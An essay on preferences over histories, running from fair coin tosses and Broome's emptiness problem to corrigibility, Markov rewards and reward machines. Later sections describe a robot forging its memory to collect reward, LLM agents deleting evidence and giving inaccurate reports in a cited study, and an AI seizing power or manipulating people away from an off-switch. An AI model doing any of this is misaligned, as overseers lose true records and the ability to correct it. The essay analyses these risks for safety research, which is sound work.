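Someone who asks an AI system to write a speech or design a poster also hands over decisions, often to get a better result with less effort. If people value only the result, they should welcome this. *Made in the Image of the Creator* (2026) reports three experiments with 651 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants felt less connected to creative work they had made with AI than to work made without it. They also found the AI-assisted work less authentic, enjoyed it less, felt less motivated, and reported more disgust, guilt and shame.

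The researchers ruled out effort justification, the tendency to value something more because one has worked hard for it, as an explanation for the loss of authenticity. They linked this loss instead to people's sense that the work contained less of their love, even after adjusting for how much effort they thought it had taken and how good they thought it was. The link is statistical, however, and people who feel that a work is not really theirs may say for that reason that it contains little of their love.

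These experiments also hold the result less fixed than experiments in which a computer draws the same offer under different odds. A poem written with AI usually differs from the one its author would have written alone, and adjusting for how good the author thinks it is cannot remove every difference. A closer comparison would be between two people who end up with the same poem, one who wrote it and one who accepted it from a machine.

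People can use AI and still feel that the work is their own. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not. People felt ownership when they had led the work, gone through several rounds of changes or rewritten the text, but not when they had merely approved the system's suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of projects they could not have completed without AI, because the vision was theirs even though the execution was not. People felt less ownership when the text no longer sounded like them or they did not understand it.

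This exploratory survey asked about tasks that participants picked themselves, so it cannot show how common these experiences are or whether rewriting causes the feeling of ownership. People may put more work into projects they already regard as their own. Wei and colleagues also found that willingness to admit using AI often had little to do with pride in the work and depended more on community norms and fear of losing credit. A company would therefore learn little about users' sense of ownership from whether they disclose the AI's help.

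Asking users directly whether the work feels like theirs would be better, but a writing assistant trained to raise their ratings could learn to create that feeling without giving them real control. For example, it could make every important choice about the argument and leave a few clumsy sentences in each draft for the user to find and rewrite.

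## A treat given by coin toss

In the ultimatum game, people accepted a poor offer more readily when it came from an unbiased draw. A mother with one treat and two children may also care how the outcome is chosen. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, as long as one of them does, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The economist Peter Diamond used a choice of this kind in 1967 to criticize utilitarianism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave the choice to a mother and asked what she should do once the coin has landed.

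Diamond was attacking John Harsanyi's argument that society should maximize the sum of its members' utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) illustrates the objection with simple numbers that also fit the treat. A child with the treat has a utility of 1 and a child without it has 0. The total is 1 whichever child the mother picks. If she tosses a coin, the expected total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, which is also 1. A utilitarian is therefore indifferent between picking a child and tossing the coin, although many people think the toss is fairer.

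If outcomes record only who gets the treat, the mother's preference also conflicts with expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and ranks options by the sum.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to the daughter | Daughter has it | Daughter has it |
| Give it to the son | Son has it | Son has it |
| Toss the coin | Daughter has it | Son has it |

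Because the mother is indifferent between the children, both outcomes must have the same value, say 10, so the toss is also worth 10. No other numbers would make the toss worth more than both outcomes, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that her preference also breaks a weaker rule called state dominance, under which two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the coin lands.

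Now let the outcomes include how the child came to have the treat.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to the daughter | Daughter has it, no toss: 10 | Daughter has it, no toss: 10 |
| Give it to the son | Son has it, no toss: 10 | Son has it, no toss: 10 |
| Toss the coin | Daughter has it after a fair toss: 11 | Son has it after a fair toss: 11 |

The toss is now worth 11, and the mother breaks neither rule. This is the same step as pairing the result of a race with how the runner won it.

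The history also explains why she honours the toss. In Machina's story, the son gets his mother to confirm beforehand that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. When his sister wins the toss, he reminds his mother of what she said and demands another. If she considers only who might get the treat from now on, she faces the same choice as before, so he is right. But the loser of the next toss could make the same demand, and she would keep tossing and never give anyone the treat.

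Machina expects a real mother to tell the boy that he has had his chance. In the second table, giving the treat to the daughter now completes a fair toss and is worth 11. Tossing again at the loser's request would create a different, less fair history. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if only one child can get a second toss after losing, that child's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. An agent whose reward depends only on the current state and action would need the state to include some record of the first toss to tell the two situations apart.

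### What the loser gets from a fair toss

The extra point for a fair toss may represent the satisfaction people take in seeing a fair procedure, rather than fairness itself. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) imagines an arbitrator who has to give an item to one of two people and tosses a coin in secret, so that nobody can get this satisfaction. A coin is still a convenient way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but neither reason makes the toss better than a direct choice by an impartial arbitrator. *Rational Bargaining* concludes that a rational arbitrator can strictly prefer a public toss if the people involved care about procedures, but not a secret one.

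Bradley and Stefánsson think that a chance of something can be good for a person in itself, even if they never get the thing. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. If the treat is worth 10 to a child and a 50% chance of it is worth 6, tossing a coin gives the two children a total of 12, compared with 10 if one child is given the treat without a toss. A secret toss would give them the same chances. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that it isn't irrational to value chances this way, not that everyone has to.

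A mother with this attitude has to decide which child gets heads before she sees the coin. If she looks first, choosing who gets heads means choosing who gets the treat. She should therefore avoid free information, which some decision theorists regard as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that she has a clear reason to avoid it, because looking too early would destroy the chances she wants to give the children.

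They also discuss a harder case with three children. Suppose the mother can give the whole treat to her eldest child or toss a coin between the younger two, but tossing uses up a little of the treat. She prefers to toss, because two children then get a chance. Once the coin has landed, she can give the winner a slightly smaller treat or the eldest the whole one. If only the amount of treat matters, she should now switch to the eldest. If she foresees that she will switch, she has no reason to toss at all.

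On Bradley and Stefánsson's account, she would take back the benefit the younger two got from the toss if she now gave the treat to the eldest. She therefore has a reason to honour the result, and because she can foresee this, she also has a reason to toss the coin. A theorist can describe her choices as depending on the past or include the chances she gave in the description of the outcome, but she does the same thing either way.

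But a fair toss is hard to describe. A mother who favours her daughter might toss an ordinary coin, planning to call for the best of three if her son wins. If her daughter wins the first toss, events are the same as in an honest toss. The words "after a fair toss" in the table therefore have to cover what the mother would have done if her son had won.

### Maurice's three choices

Once an outcome can include its history, it is hard to say what it must leave out. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, with an example that *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines in detail. Maurice chooses staying at home over a trip to Rome, and Rome over mountaineering, but mountaineering over staying at home.

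Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. That breaks transitivity, one of the least controversial rules of rational choice. He replies that there are two ways of staying at home. Staying at home instead of going to Rome is merely pleasant, whereas staying at home instead of going mountaineering would make him look like a coward. His ranking, from best to worst, is then

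home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering)

All three of his choices fit this ranking, which contains no cycle.

But anyone can use this defence. Suppose we always describe an option together with the alternative, as in "Rome instead of home". Three destinations then give six outcomes, each of which appears in only one of the three possible choices. Preferences can form a cycle only if different choices share outcomes, and these choices share none. The same is true of ten destinations, which give 90 outcomes and 45 choices. Maurice's preferences would therefore count as transitive whatever he picked. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choices.

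Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If it is rational to want to avoid looking like a coward, Maurice is consistent. If it isn't, staying at home counts as a single outcome, and his choices form a cycle. Broome also suggests a variant that keeps the finer descriptions but requires Maurice to be indifferent between outcomes when he has no good reason to prefer either.

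Broome's own theory of fairness supports the mother. As *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) explains it, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that she get it. Two patients who have waited equally long for a kidney and are otherwise alike have equal claims. One of them must go without, but a lottery gives that patient what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney. The son who loses the toss gets something similar, so the mother has a reason to distinguish a treat won by a fair toss from one she gives without a toss.

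Another mother might prefer to give out treats while carrying a coin minted in an even year. If we write 11 in the table for even years and 10 for odd ones, she satisfies expected utility theory just as well as the first mother. Broome's rule excludes this distinction unless someone has a reason to care about the coin's year.

The rule implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, even if they are consistent with a person's other preferences. Many decision theorists, following David Hume, deny this and require only consistency. Broome (1993) argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that their position is unstable, because requiring consistency does not constrain anyone's actual choices if the theorists refuse to say which distinctions are reasonable.

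Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, thinks Broome's remedy is too strict. On his view, Maurice can be rational if he cares about the difference between his two ways of staying at home, whether or not anyone else thinks he should. If he never noticed that his choices formed a cycle, or noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. To find out whether he cares about the difference, we can ask whether he would rather turn down Rome and stay at home than go mountaineering. He could never face this choice, because the first option exists only when Rome is the alternative, but he can imagine it.

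Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing, so she picks mountaineering over home, and she loves Rome even more, so she picks Rome over mountaineering. But being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she picks home over Rome. Her choices seem reasonable, yet nothing suggests that she would give the answer Dreier requires, because what matters to her is the relation between Rome and home. Someone else might happen to give that answer even though it had nothing to do with their reasons. In Mamou's view, decision theory starts from a description that already contains whatever matters to the person, and a separate theory is needed to judge that description.

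Dreier's approach suits people like Maurice, who have concerns of their own that we can ask about, but it is less useful for writing a machine's objective. If the objective gives an extra point for coins minted in even years, a system that maximizes it will act as if the year mattered. The designer therefore has to decide which differences deserve a preference, as Broome's rule requires.

### A utility function for any behaviour

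The same problem came up in AI safety, in a dispute about what goals highly capable systems will have. The example of a restaurant customer who pays to swap one pizza for another and then back comes from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Byrnes discusses in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The customer's preferences are circular, so others can extract money from him indefinitely, which makes him a "money pump". Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent would avoid such losses, so it should behave as if it were maximizing a utility function.

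For end states, the argument works as follows. Let U(pizza, m) be the value of ending up with a certain pizza and m cents. If the customer pays a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, then

U(mushroom, m − 1) > U(pineapple, m)

If he then pays another cent to swap back,

U(pineapple, m − 2) > U(mushroom, m − 1)

Together these give U(pineapple, m − 2) > U(pineapple, m), so he would rather have the same pizza and less money. No end-state objective that increases with money allows this, but a utility over histories can, for instance by counting the waiter's trips to the kitchen.

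Some people concluded that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would pursue goals in the outside world, and might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching them. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that consistency alone does not imply this, because any behaviour is optimal under a function that gives 1 to the history it produces and 0 to all others. This holds even when chance affects the outcome, since the function can give 1 to every history that the agent's policy might lead to.

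A robot that only twitches maximizes a function of this kind, and so does a rock. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object perfectly maximizes some utility function. This is Broome's emptiness problem again. Maurice describes each option by its alternative, while Shah describes each action by everything that came before it. Shah later read Dreier's paper and wrote that it contained basically all the technical content of his own argument.

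One could object that nobody had functions like this in mind, and require that utility depend only on the state of the world, with no log of past actions included in the state. That would rule out Shah's construction and make the customer's behaviour a mistake again, provided he values money. But it would also rule out the mother's preference for a fair toss, and the demand for consistency gives us no reason to expect an AI system to care only about states.

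Another reply is that the function should be simple. An agent that receives 300 yes-or-no observations could see any of about 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate, arbitrary response to each one, so the agent's behaviour has to follow from something much shorter than a full list of responses. That rules out most of the functions in Shah's argument, but some goals that aren't sensible are simple too. "Always twitch" is a very short rule, and a preference for even-year coins takes no more words to state than a preference for fair tosses.

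Fixing the function in advance works better. Shah's construction fits the function to behavior that is already known, so the behavior can't contradict it. If we say beforehand that the customer values the waiter's trips at two cents each, we predict that he will keep swapping at a price of one cent and stop at three, which could turn out to be wrong. Designers also fix the function in advance whenever they write down an objective before training a system on it. But these predictions come from the chosen function, and designers can't work out which function to choose from consistency alone.

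Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the pressure towards consistency still matters. An agent that already cares about results, but pursues them wastefully, has a reason to become more systematic. Yudkowsky also argues that if developers reward a system for its results, circular behaviour gets less reward and tends to disappear, along with any preference for circular histories. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue results, though it depends on how developers train them. It is also a reason to worry that these systems may not value a toss being fair or a degree being earned, because such training gives them no reason to care how they get their results.

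### Humans who remain in control

Byrnes draws a more hopeful conclusion from Shah's argument. If an agent can consistently care about more than the distant future, perhaps we can build one that cares about staying under human control. He wants a corrigible AI system, which lets people switch it off and repairs its off-switch if it breaks, but does not try to get people to press the switch.

A numerical example illustrates his contrast between remaining in control and ultimately winding up in control. A system chooses between two four-year plans, and each year gets a 1 if humans are in control and a 0 if they are not.

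| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | "Humans ultimately wind up in control" | "Humans remain in control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work under human control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seize power, then return it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score for winding up in control is the entry for year 4, so the plans tie. If three years of unchecked power would help the system with its other goals, it will seize power. The score for remaining in control is the lowest entry in the row, so the plans get different scores. A plan that interrupted human control for a single year would also score 0.

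Byrnes illustrates his proposal with a system that makes paperclips, a standard toy goal in AI safety. The system scores each plan against two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that humans will remain in control, then combines the scores, for example as a weighted average. Byrnes expects such a system to keep human control as a criterion, because a plan to remove that criterion would score badly on control. He accepts that the system would make fewer paperclips than one that scored plans on paperclips alone.

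With a weighted average, enough paperclips can make up for a loss of control. If control counts for 100 points and each million paperclips for one point, a plan to seize power and make 200 million extra paperclips scores higher than one that keeps control. The runner who cheats when her chance of winning fairly is too small makes the same sort of trade. The system could instead reject any plan with a low score for control. But the commenter who called Byrnes's proposal too abstract also doubts that a system cautious enough to be safe would still be useful. He or she also expects a powerful optimizer to find plans that score well on both control and paperclips but aren't what anyone wanted.

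Filling in the table above requires being able to tell whether humans are in control in a given year, so the table does not provide the mathematical definition this commenter asked for. A system might persuade people to approve everything it proposes, and an observer who checked only for approval would write 1 in every column. Without a definition, nobody can work out which plan of this sort would score best.

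Letting the objective depend on history is also less new than Byrnes first thought. Another commenter pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already done this. One paper describes a system that acts, makes an observation and acts again, with a utility function that covers all three steps, but the problem remained open.

Byrnes replies that people act on ideas of this kind without a formula. "Going to the football game" includes what someone does now, what she will do later and what she expects to happen there. Nobody knows how to express it mathematically, but people still make plans around it. This is good evidence that an agent can act on such an idea, but weaker evidence that the idea would still work under a powerful search, because a football fan doesn't look through millions of unusual plans for the one that best fits that phrase.

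In the same exchange, Byrnes wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research over the previous two years. He had meant the post to answer the claim that such an approach was bound to fail, and did not consider it a working plan. He also wrote, in a note added to the post, that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to act on preferences about the distant future. He still wants them to have other preferences as well.

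Another objection is that control depends on what would happen if people made a different choice. Byrnes suggested a ranking of histories that seemed to capture what someone with an off-switch wants. It is best if she doesn't press the switch, next best if she presses it and the system turns off, and worst if she presses it and the system stays on. These histories could score, say, 2, 1 and 0 points. The commenter who raised the objection replied that the system can then gain a point by manipulating or forcing her into never pressing the switch.

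Giving the two better histories the same score would remove that incentive, but the system could still disconnect the switch and then make sure nobody pressed it. The ranking only requires the system to turn off whenever someone presses the switch, while people want it to turn off because someone pressed the switch. If nobody presses it all year, a working switch and a disconnected one get the same score.

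## A robot told to keep to one direction

The score for humans remaining in control covers all four years of a plan at once. Reinforcement learning usually adds up a separate number for each step, and with a Markov reward each number depends only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues found some very simple tasks that a designer cannot convey to an agent with Markov rewards. In one, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, which can be any of the four.

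The state is the square the robot is in. Suppose two robots are in the same square and both step left. One has gone left from the start, while the other has just turned left after going up. Only the robot that never turned is doing what the designer wants. But a Markov reward depends only on the square and the action, so both robots get the same reward.

### What counts as a task

People can mean different things by a task, so Abel and colleagues used three definitions. In all three, a policy always takes the same action in the same state.

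A designer can specify the direction task by listing its acceptable policies, which are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. A reward function expresses the task if all four earn the same expected total reward from the start state and every other policy earns less.

Such a list treats all bad policies alike. A designer who thinks walking into a fire is worse than standing still can rank the policies instead, leaving some unranked if necessary. The expected totals then have to follow the ranking.

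If it matters how the robot reaches its goal, the designer can rank histories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues give the example of ranking safely reaching the goal in under thirty steps above only reaching a subgoal in under twenty. The total discounted rewards must then put the histories in the same order.

Abel and colleagues prove that each definition of a task includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Ranking histories therefore doesn't help if the designer must then turn the ranking into a reward that ignores the past.

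### Why no Markov reward works

The proof is easiest to follow with two states, A and B, and two actions, 1 and 2. The robot visits both states, and its actions earn rewards but don't affect where it goes next. Let 12 stand for the policy that takes action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B, and likewise for 11, 21 and 22. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so only 12 and 21 are acceptable. As in the direction task, the right action in one state depends on the action taken in another.

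Let n_A and n_B be the number of visits to each state, with later visits counting for less because of the discount γ. These numbers are the same for all four policies because the actions don't affect the robot's movement. If r(A, 1) is the reward for taking action 1 in state A, the expected totals are

V₁₁ = n_A r(A, 1) + n_B r(B, 1)

V₂₂ = n_A r(A, 2) + n_B r(B, 2)

V₁₂ = n_A r(A, 1) + n_B r(B, 2)

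V₂₁ = n_A r(A, 2) + n_B r(B, 1)

The unacceptable policies together collect the same four terms as the acceptable ones, so

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

Suppose 12 and 21 both earn V, the highest total that any policy can earn. Then 11 and 22 together earn 2V, and since neither can earn more than V, each earns exactly V. So any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal.

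The designer could relax the requirement and let acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. This helps with some tasks. For example, if only 22 is unacceptable, the designer can give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so that only 22 earns nothing. But it doesn't help here, because the rewards of 12 and 21 add up to the same total as those of 11 and 22, so 12 and 21 can't each earn more than both 11 and 22.

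The runner who would rather lose than win after cheating posed the same problem, because no fixed number of points for winning matched his preferences. A Markov reward also gives each action in each state a fixed number of points, regardless of what the robot does in other states.

The argument also works on a grid. In a plain-language summary of their work, Abel and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor that runs around a central block. The robot's task is to go all the way around in either direction. Suppose a Markov reward makes both directions optimal. Each route passes through every square, so in every square both moves must be equally good. Any mixture of the two moves is then also optimal, including stepping back and forth between two neighboring squares forever.

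On an open grid, the direction task also fails for a less interesting reason. A robot that goes left from its starting square never visits the rows above, so it earns the same total whether its policy is to go left everywhere or to go left in its own row and up in all the others. But the task counts the second policy as unacceptable. Abel and colleagues point out this problem with unvisited states in another example. It doesn't affect the two-state proof, where the robot visits both states.

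### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions, and so 81 policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount, how randomly the robot moved, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set.

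In nearly every setting, some of the sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the policies in them became more different, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. The direction task is an extreme case, because its four policies differ in every square. But people don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a task people want will be impossible to express.

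Abel and colleagues give a procedure that, for any task in a finite environment, either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It writes the task's requirements as linear inequalities, with the rewards as the unknowns, and solves them with linear programming.

Given a list of acceptable policies, the procedure compares each one only with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with an improvement at each step. If the starting policy is unacceptable, these changes must pass through one of the neighbours on the way to the optimum. On a grid of 108 squares, the four acceptable policies in the direction task have at most 4 × 108 × 3 = 1,296 neighbours, out of about 10⁶⁵ policies in total.

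The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But the input can be enormous if the designer wants to rank every policy. The answer also holds only for the environments the designer has considered. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Giving the robot a memory

The direction task becomes easy if the robot's state includes the direction it has been going. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a general way to do this, called a reward machine. It is a small automaton with a fixed number of memory states. After each step it takes an event as input, such as "moved left", updates its memory and outputs a reward. A labelling function produces these events from what happens in the environment.

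A machine for the direction task needs six memory states: one for the start, one for each direction and one for having turned. These are the rules for a robot that begins by going left, and the other directions work the same way.

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Moves left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Moves left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Moves any other way | Turned | 0 |
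| Turned | Moves any way | Turned | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, a robot that never turns earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whichever of the four directions it takes. A robot that goes left ten times and then turns earns about 6.5, and every other policy that turns also earns less than 10.

The reward still depends on the past, but only through the memory. If we treat each combination of square and memory as a single state, the reward is Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses this construction to prove that a standard learning algorithm still converges to an optimal policy under its usual conditions.

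The extra memory adds little computation, since a grid of 108 squares and six memory states give only 648 combinations. By comparison, a robot with four possible moves has over a trillion possible sequences of twenty moves. A reward machine is therefore a practical way to write a utility over histories, as long as a few memory states can hold everything about the past that matters.

Rewarding a robot for keeping to one direction may not get the designer what they want. A robot that keeps going left will eventually reach a wall. If it stays in place whenever it moves into the wall, it can push against it forever and still collect a reward of 1 per step. A designer who wanted the robot to cover ground would need another event for hitting a wall.

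*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives an example with more steps, in which a robot has to pick up equipment, find gold or platinum, and bring it to a market without stepping into a trap. Two robots can both be in the market square when only one has brought anything to sell, and the reward machine's memory of earlier steps distinguishes them.

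| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Finds equipment | Equipped | 0 |
| Equipped | Finds gold | Has gold | 0 |
| Equipped | Finds platinum | Has platinum | 0 |
| Has gold | Reaches the market | Finished | 1 |
| Has platinum | Reaches the market | Finished | 1.1 |
| Any | Steps into a trap | Finished | 0 |

Any other event leaves the memory unchanged and gives no reward. A robot that finds gold before it has equipment gets no reward for it, and one that finds platinum after gold still gets only the reward for gold. If γ is 0.99, platinum is worth a detour of at most nine extra steps, because 1.1 × 0.99⁹ is just above 1 and 1.1 × 0.99¹⁰ is just below it.

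If the machine had a different final memory for each way of finishing, such as "sold gold" and "sold platinum", an end-state objective could give the right score from the last entry alone. An end-state objective can therefore take history into account, as long as the end state includes an accurate record of it.

### What a small memory leaves out

Some tasks need more memory than any fixed number of states can hold. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. An ordinary reward machine would need a different state for every possible route, and routes can be arbitrarily long.

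Their machine adds a stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the pile. On the way out, it removes the top move and checks that the robot does the opposite. A route of ten moves can produce any of over a million different piles, far too many for the robot to learn a separate response to each. But in this maze, the robot only needs to see the top symbol to know where to go next. Varricchione and colleagues give a way to check whether a few top symbols are enough for other tasks.

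Other researchers have relaxed the requirement that events and rewards be clear-cut. Ore varies in purity and market prices change, so the mining robot's reward may be 0.95 one day and 1.05 the next. Existing methods that infer the machine from the robot's experience then either find no machine that fits or build an enormous one that treats every fluctuation as a rule. Corazza and colleagues let the machine give random rewards and provide a method for learning their averages. The method needs a known limit on the size of the fluctuations, which must be small enough that different kinds of reward can still be told apart.

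In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) define events over measurements that change with time, such as a car's distance from the car in front. They also run several reward machines side by side and add up their weighted rewards. This makes requirements easier to combine, but a high reward from one machine can make up for a low one from another, as with the weighted average of paperclips and human control.

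All of these machines depend on somebody defining the events. Krug and Neider regard the hand-made labelling function as a serious obstacle, because someone has to write and extend it for every environment and task. Their machines read the state directly, checking, for example, whether the robot's coordinates lie inside a certain office. This saves work, but if the state wrongly places the robot in that office, the machine will still record a visit.

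### False entries from an accurate sensor

A small error rate can make a record surprisingly unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Two of the 108 squares in its environment contain a coffee machine, and the robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee.

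If 10,800 readings were spread evenly over the grid, 200 would be taken at a coffee machine. The sensor would go off in 198 of those and in 106 of the other 10,600, so only about 65% of its 304 alarms would be correct. A reward machine that treated every alarm as correct would often record that the robot had coffee when it had none.

Parac and colleagues instead keep a probability for each memory state. After one alarm, the probability that the robot has coffee is about 65%, and later events raise or lower it. Their method also learns the machine from the robot's experience. On most of their tasks, it did about as well as a machine written by hand. An earlier method that assumed perfect labels did much worse once the sensors made mistakes.

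With 80% accurate sensors, the lowest accuracy tested, robots learned to visit up to three places in the right order, but performance began to fall at four places and fell drastically at five. If each detection is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 33% of the time.

The method also assumes that the robot always knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. But a supervisor who sees only the end state might count the attempt as a success if the robot arrives at the office with coffee from somewhere else.

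*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. A language model writes the reward machine from a plain English description, and a model that interprets images supplies the events. The method too keeps probabilities, and it adds facts about how the environment works. For example, if the machine is told that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a single mistaken report that the drawer is open does not make it treat the task as finished. Robots trained this way succeeded more often than robots trained with other rewards based on image models.

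Probabilities help most when errors are random. An optimizer can exploit an error that happens reliably in the same place. If a brown box always sets off the coffee sensor and is closer than the coffee machine, the robot will earn its reward sooner by visiting the box, and training will reinforce that route.

### A forged record

A robot can also change the record without fooling any sensor. Suppose the mining robot's memory is a file on its own computer, and one of its actions is to write to that file. The market is four moves away, while the honest route through the equipment and the platinum takes twenty. With γ = 0.99, the honest route earns 1.1 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.91.

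The robot could instead write "has platinum" in the file and walk straight to the market. That takes five steps and earns 1.1 × 0.99⁴, or about 1.06, so a reward-maximizing robot will forge the entry. Afterwards its square and memory are exactly the same as if it had done the work, so the two cases that the memory was meant to separate are a matched pair again.

A buyer could expose this forgery by asking to see the platinum, but the direction task has no such check. A robot that turns and then changes its memory from "turned" to "up" may be in the same square, with the same memory, as a robot that has gone up from the start, and nothing else about its position needs to differ.

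The proof that a reward machine works assumes that the machine's memory changes only according to its rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about rewards in general. It explains that reinforcement learning theory places the source of the reward outside the agent's environment, but that for an AI system with general abilities, the computer that stores the reward is part of that environment. Even if such a system has no chance to tamper with its reward during training, it may later work out that it can.

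*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) credits Tom Everitt and colleagues with distinguishing between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. The mining robot would tamper with the function if it changed the price of platinum from 1.1 to 1,000. If it instead wrote "has platinum" in its memory, it would falsify an input. Protecting the payment rule is therefore not enough if the robot can still edit the memory that the rule uses.

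The designer could add an event for writing to the file and make it end the task with no reward. But something has to detect and record that event, and the robot may be able to alter that record too. Adding more records helps only if there is at least one that the robot cannot alter.

### Records that AI agents leave behind

AI agents that write and run software often work in the folders that hold the evidence of what they did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a simple data task in a folder with a planted file. The file had the same name as a standard Python module, so a program could load it by mistake and run its hidden code, which left a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every change to the files.

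The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 10 of those, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, so the final state no longer showed that the code had run. The agents' final reports were poor evidence too. Of the 62 reports, 49 did not mention the security problem and three denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which it ran 19 times. In another trial, where the code never ran, the agent wrote its own report to the marker's location, which made it look as though the code had run.

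An agent can erase evidence while tidying up its folder, so these results don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. But an objective that penalized the marker's presence at the end would reward deleting it, whatever the agent's reason.

Sealing the record is a limited remedy, because a seal can only show that nobody has changed the record since it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent's commands and usually also write the record of its work. They made one harness leave out or invent parts of the record as it wrote, and protected each entry with a cryptographic seal. The seals passed verification in all 28 runs.

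Careful reading did not solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

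Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept the second record outside the harness, logging what the harness and the AI model sent each other and which processes ran. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed a fault nobody had planted. When a model sent several commands at once, a widely used harness rejected them and recorded neither the commands nor the rejection.

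In the mining robot's case, the equipment store and the mine could each keep their own log. The robot could still write "has platinum" in its file, but the mine's log would show that it had never been there. This works only if the logs do not depend on the same faulty source. If a painted stone sets off the robot's platinum detector, and the mine's log simply copies the detector's signal, the two records will match and both will be wrong.

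## A summit climbed or reached by helicopter

If the mine keeps a log that the robot cannot alter, the robot can no longer claim work it never did. But an optimizer that gets credit for overcoming obstacles can still create an obstacle and then really overcome it, and every step it claims will match an accurate log. Achievements are especially vulnerable to this because difficulty is part of what makes them achievements.

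On 14 May 2005, the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Mount Everest and stayed for 3 minutes and 50 seconds, according to PlanetMountain's *Everest helicopter touchdown*. The flying was remarkable, but a passenger who stepped out would have achieved nothing, despite standing where climbers stand after weeks of effort. An objective that records only who has reached the summit would score the passenger and the climbers the same, and an optimizer would choose the helicopter because it is easier.

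### What makes a climb an achievement

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not have value in itself, since being on top of a mountain has none. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most adults.

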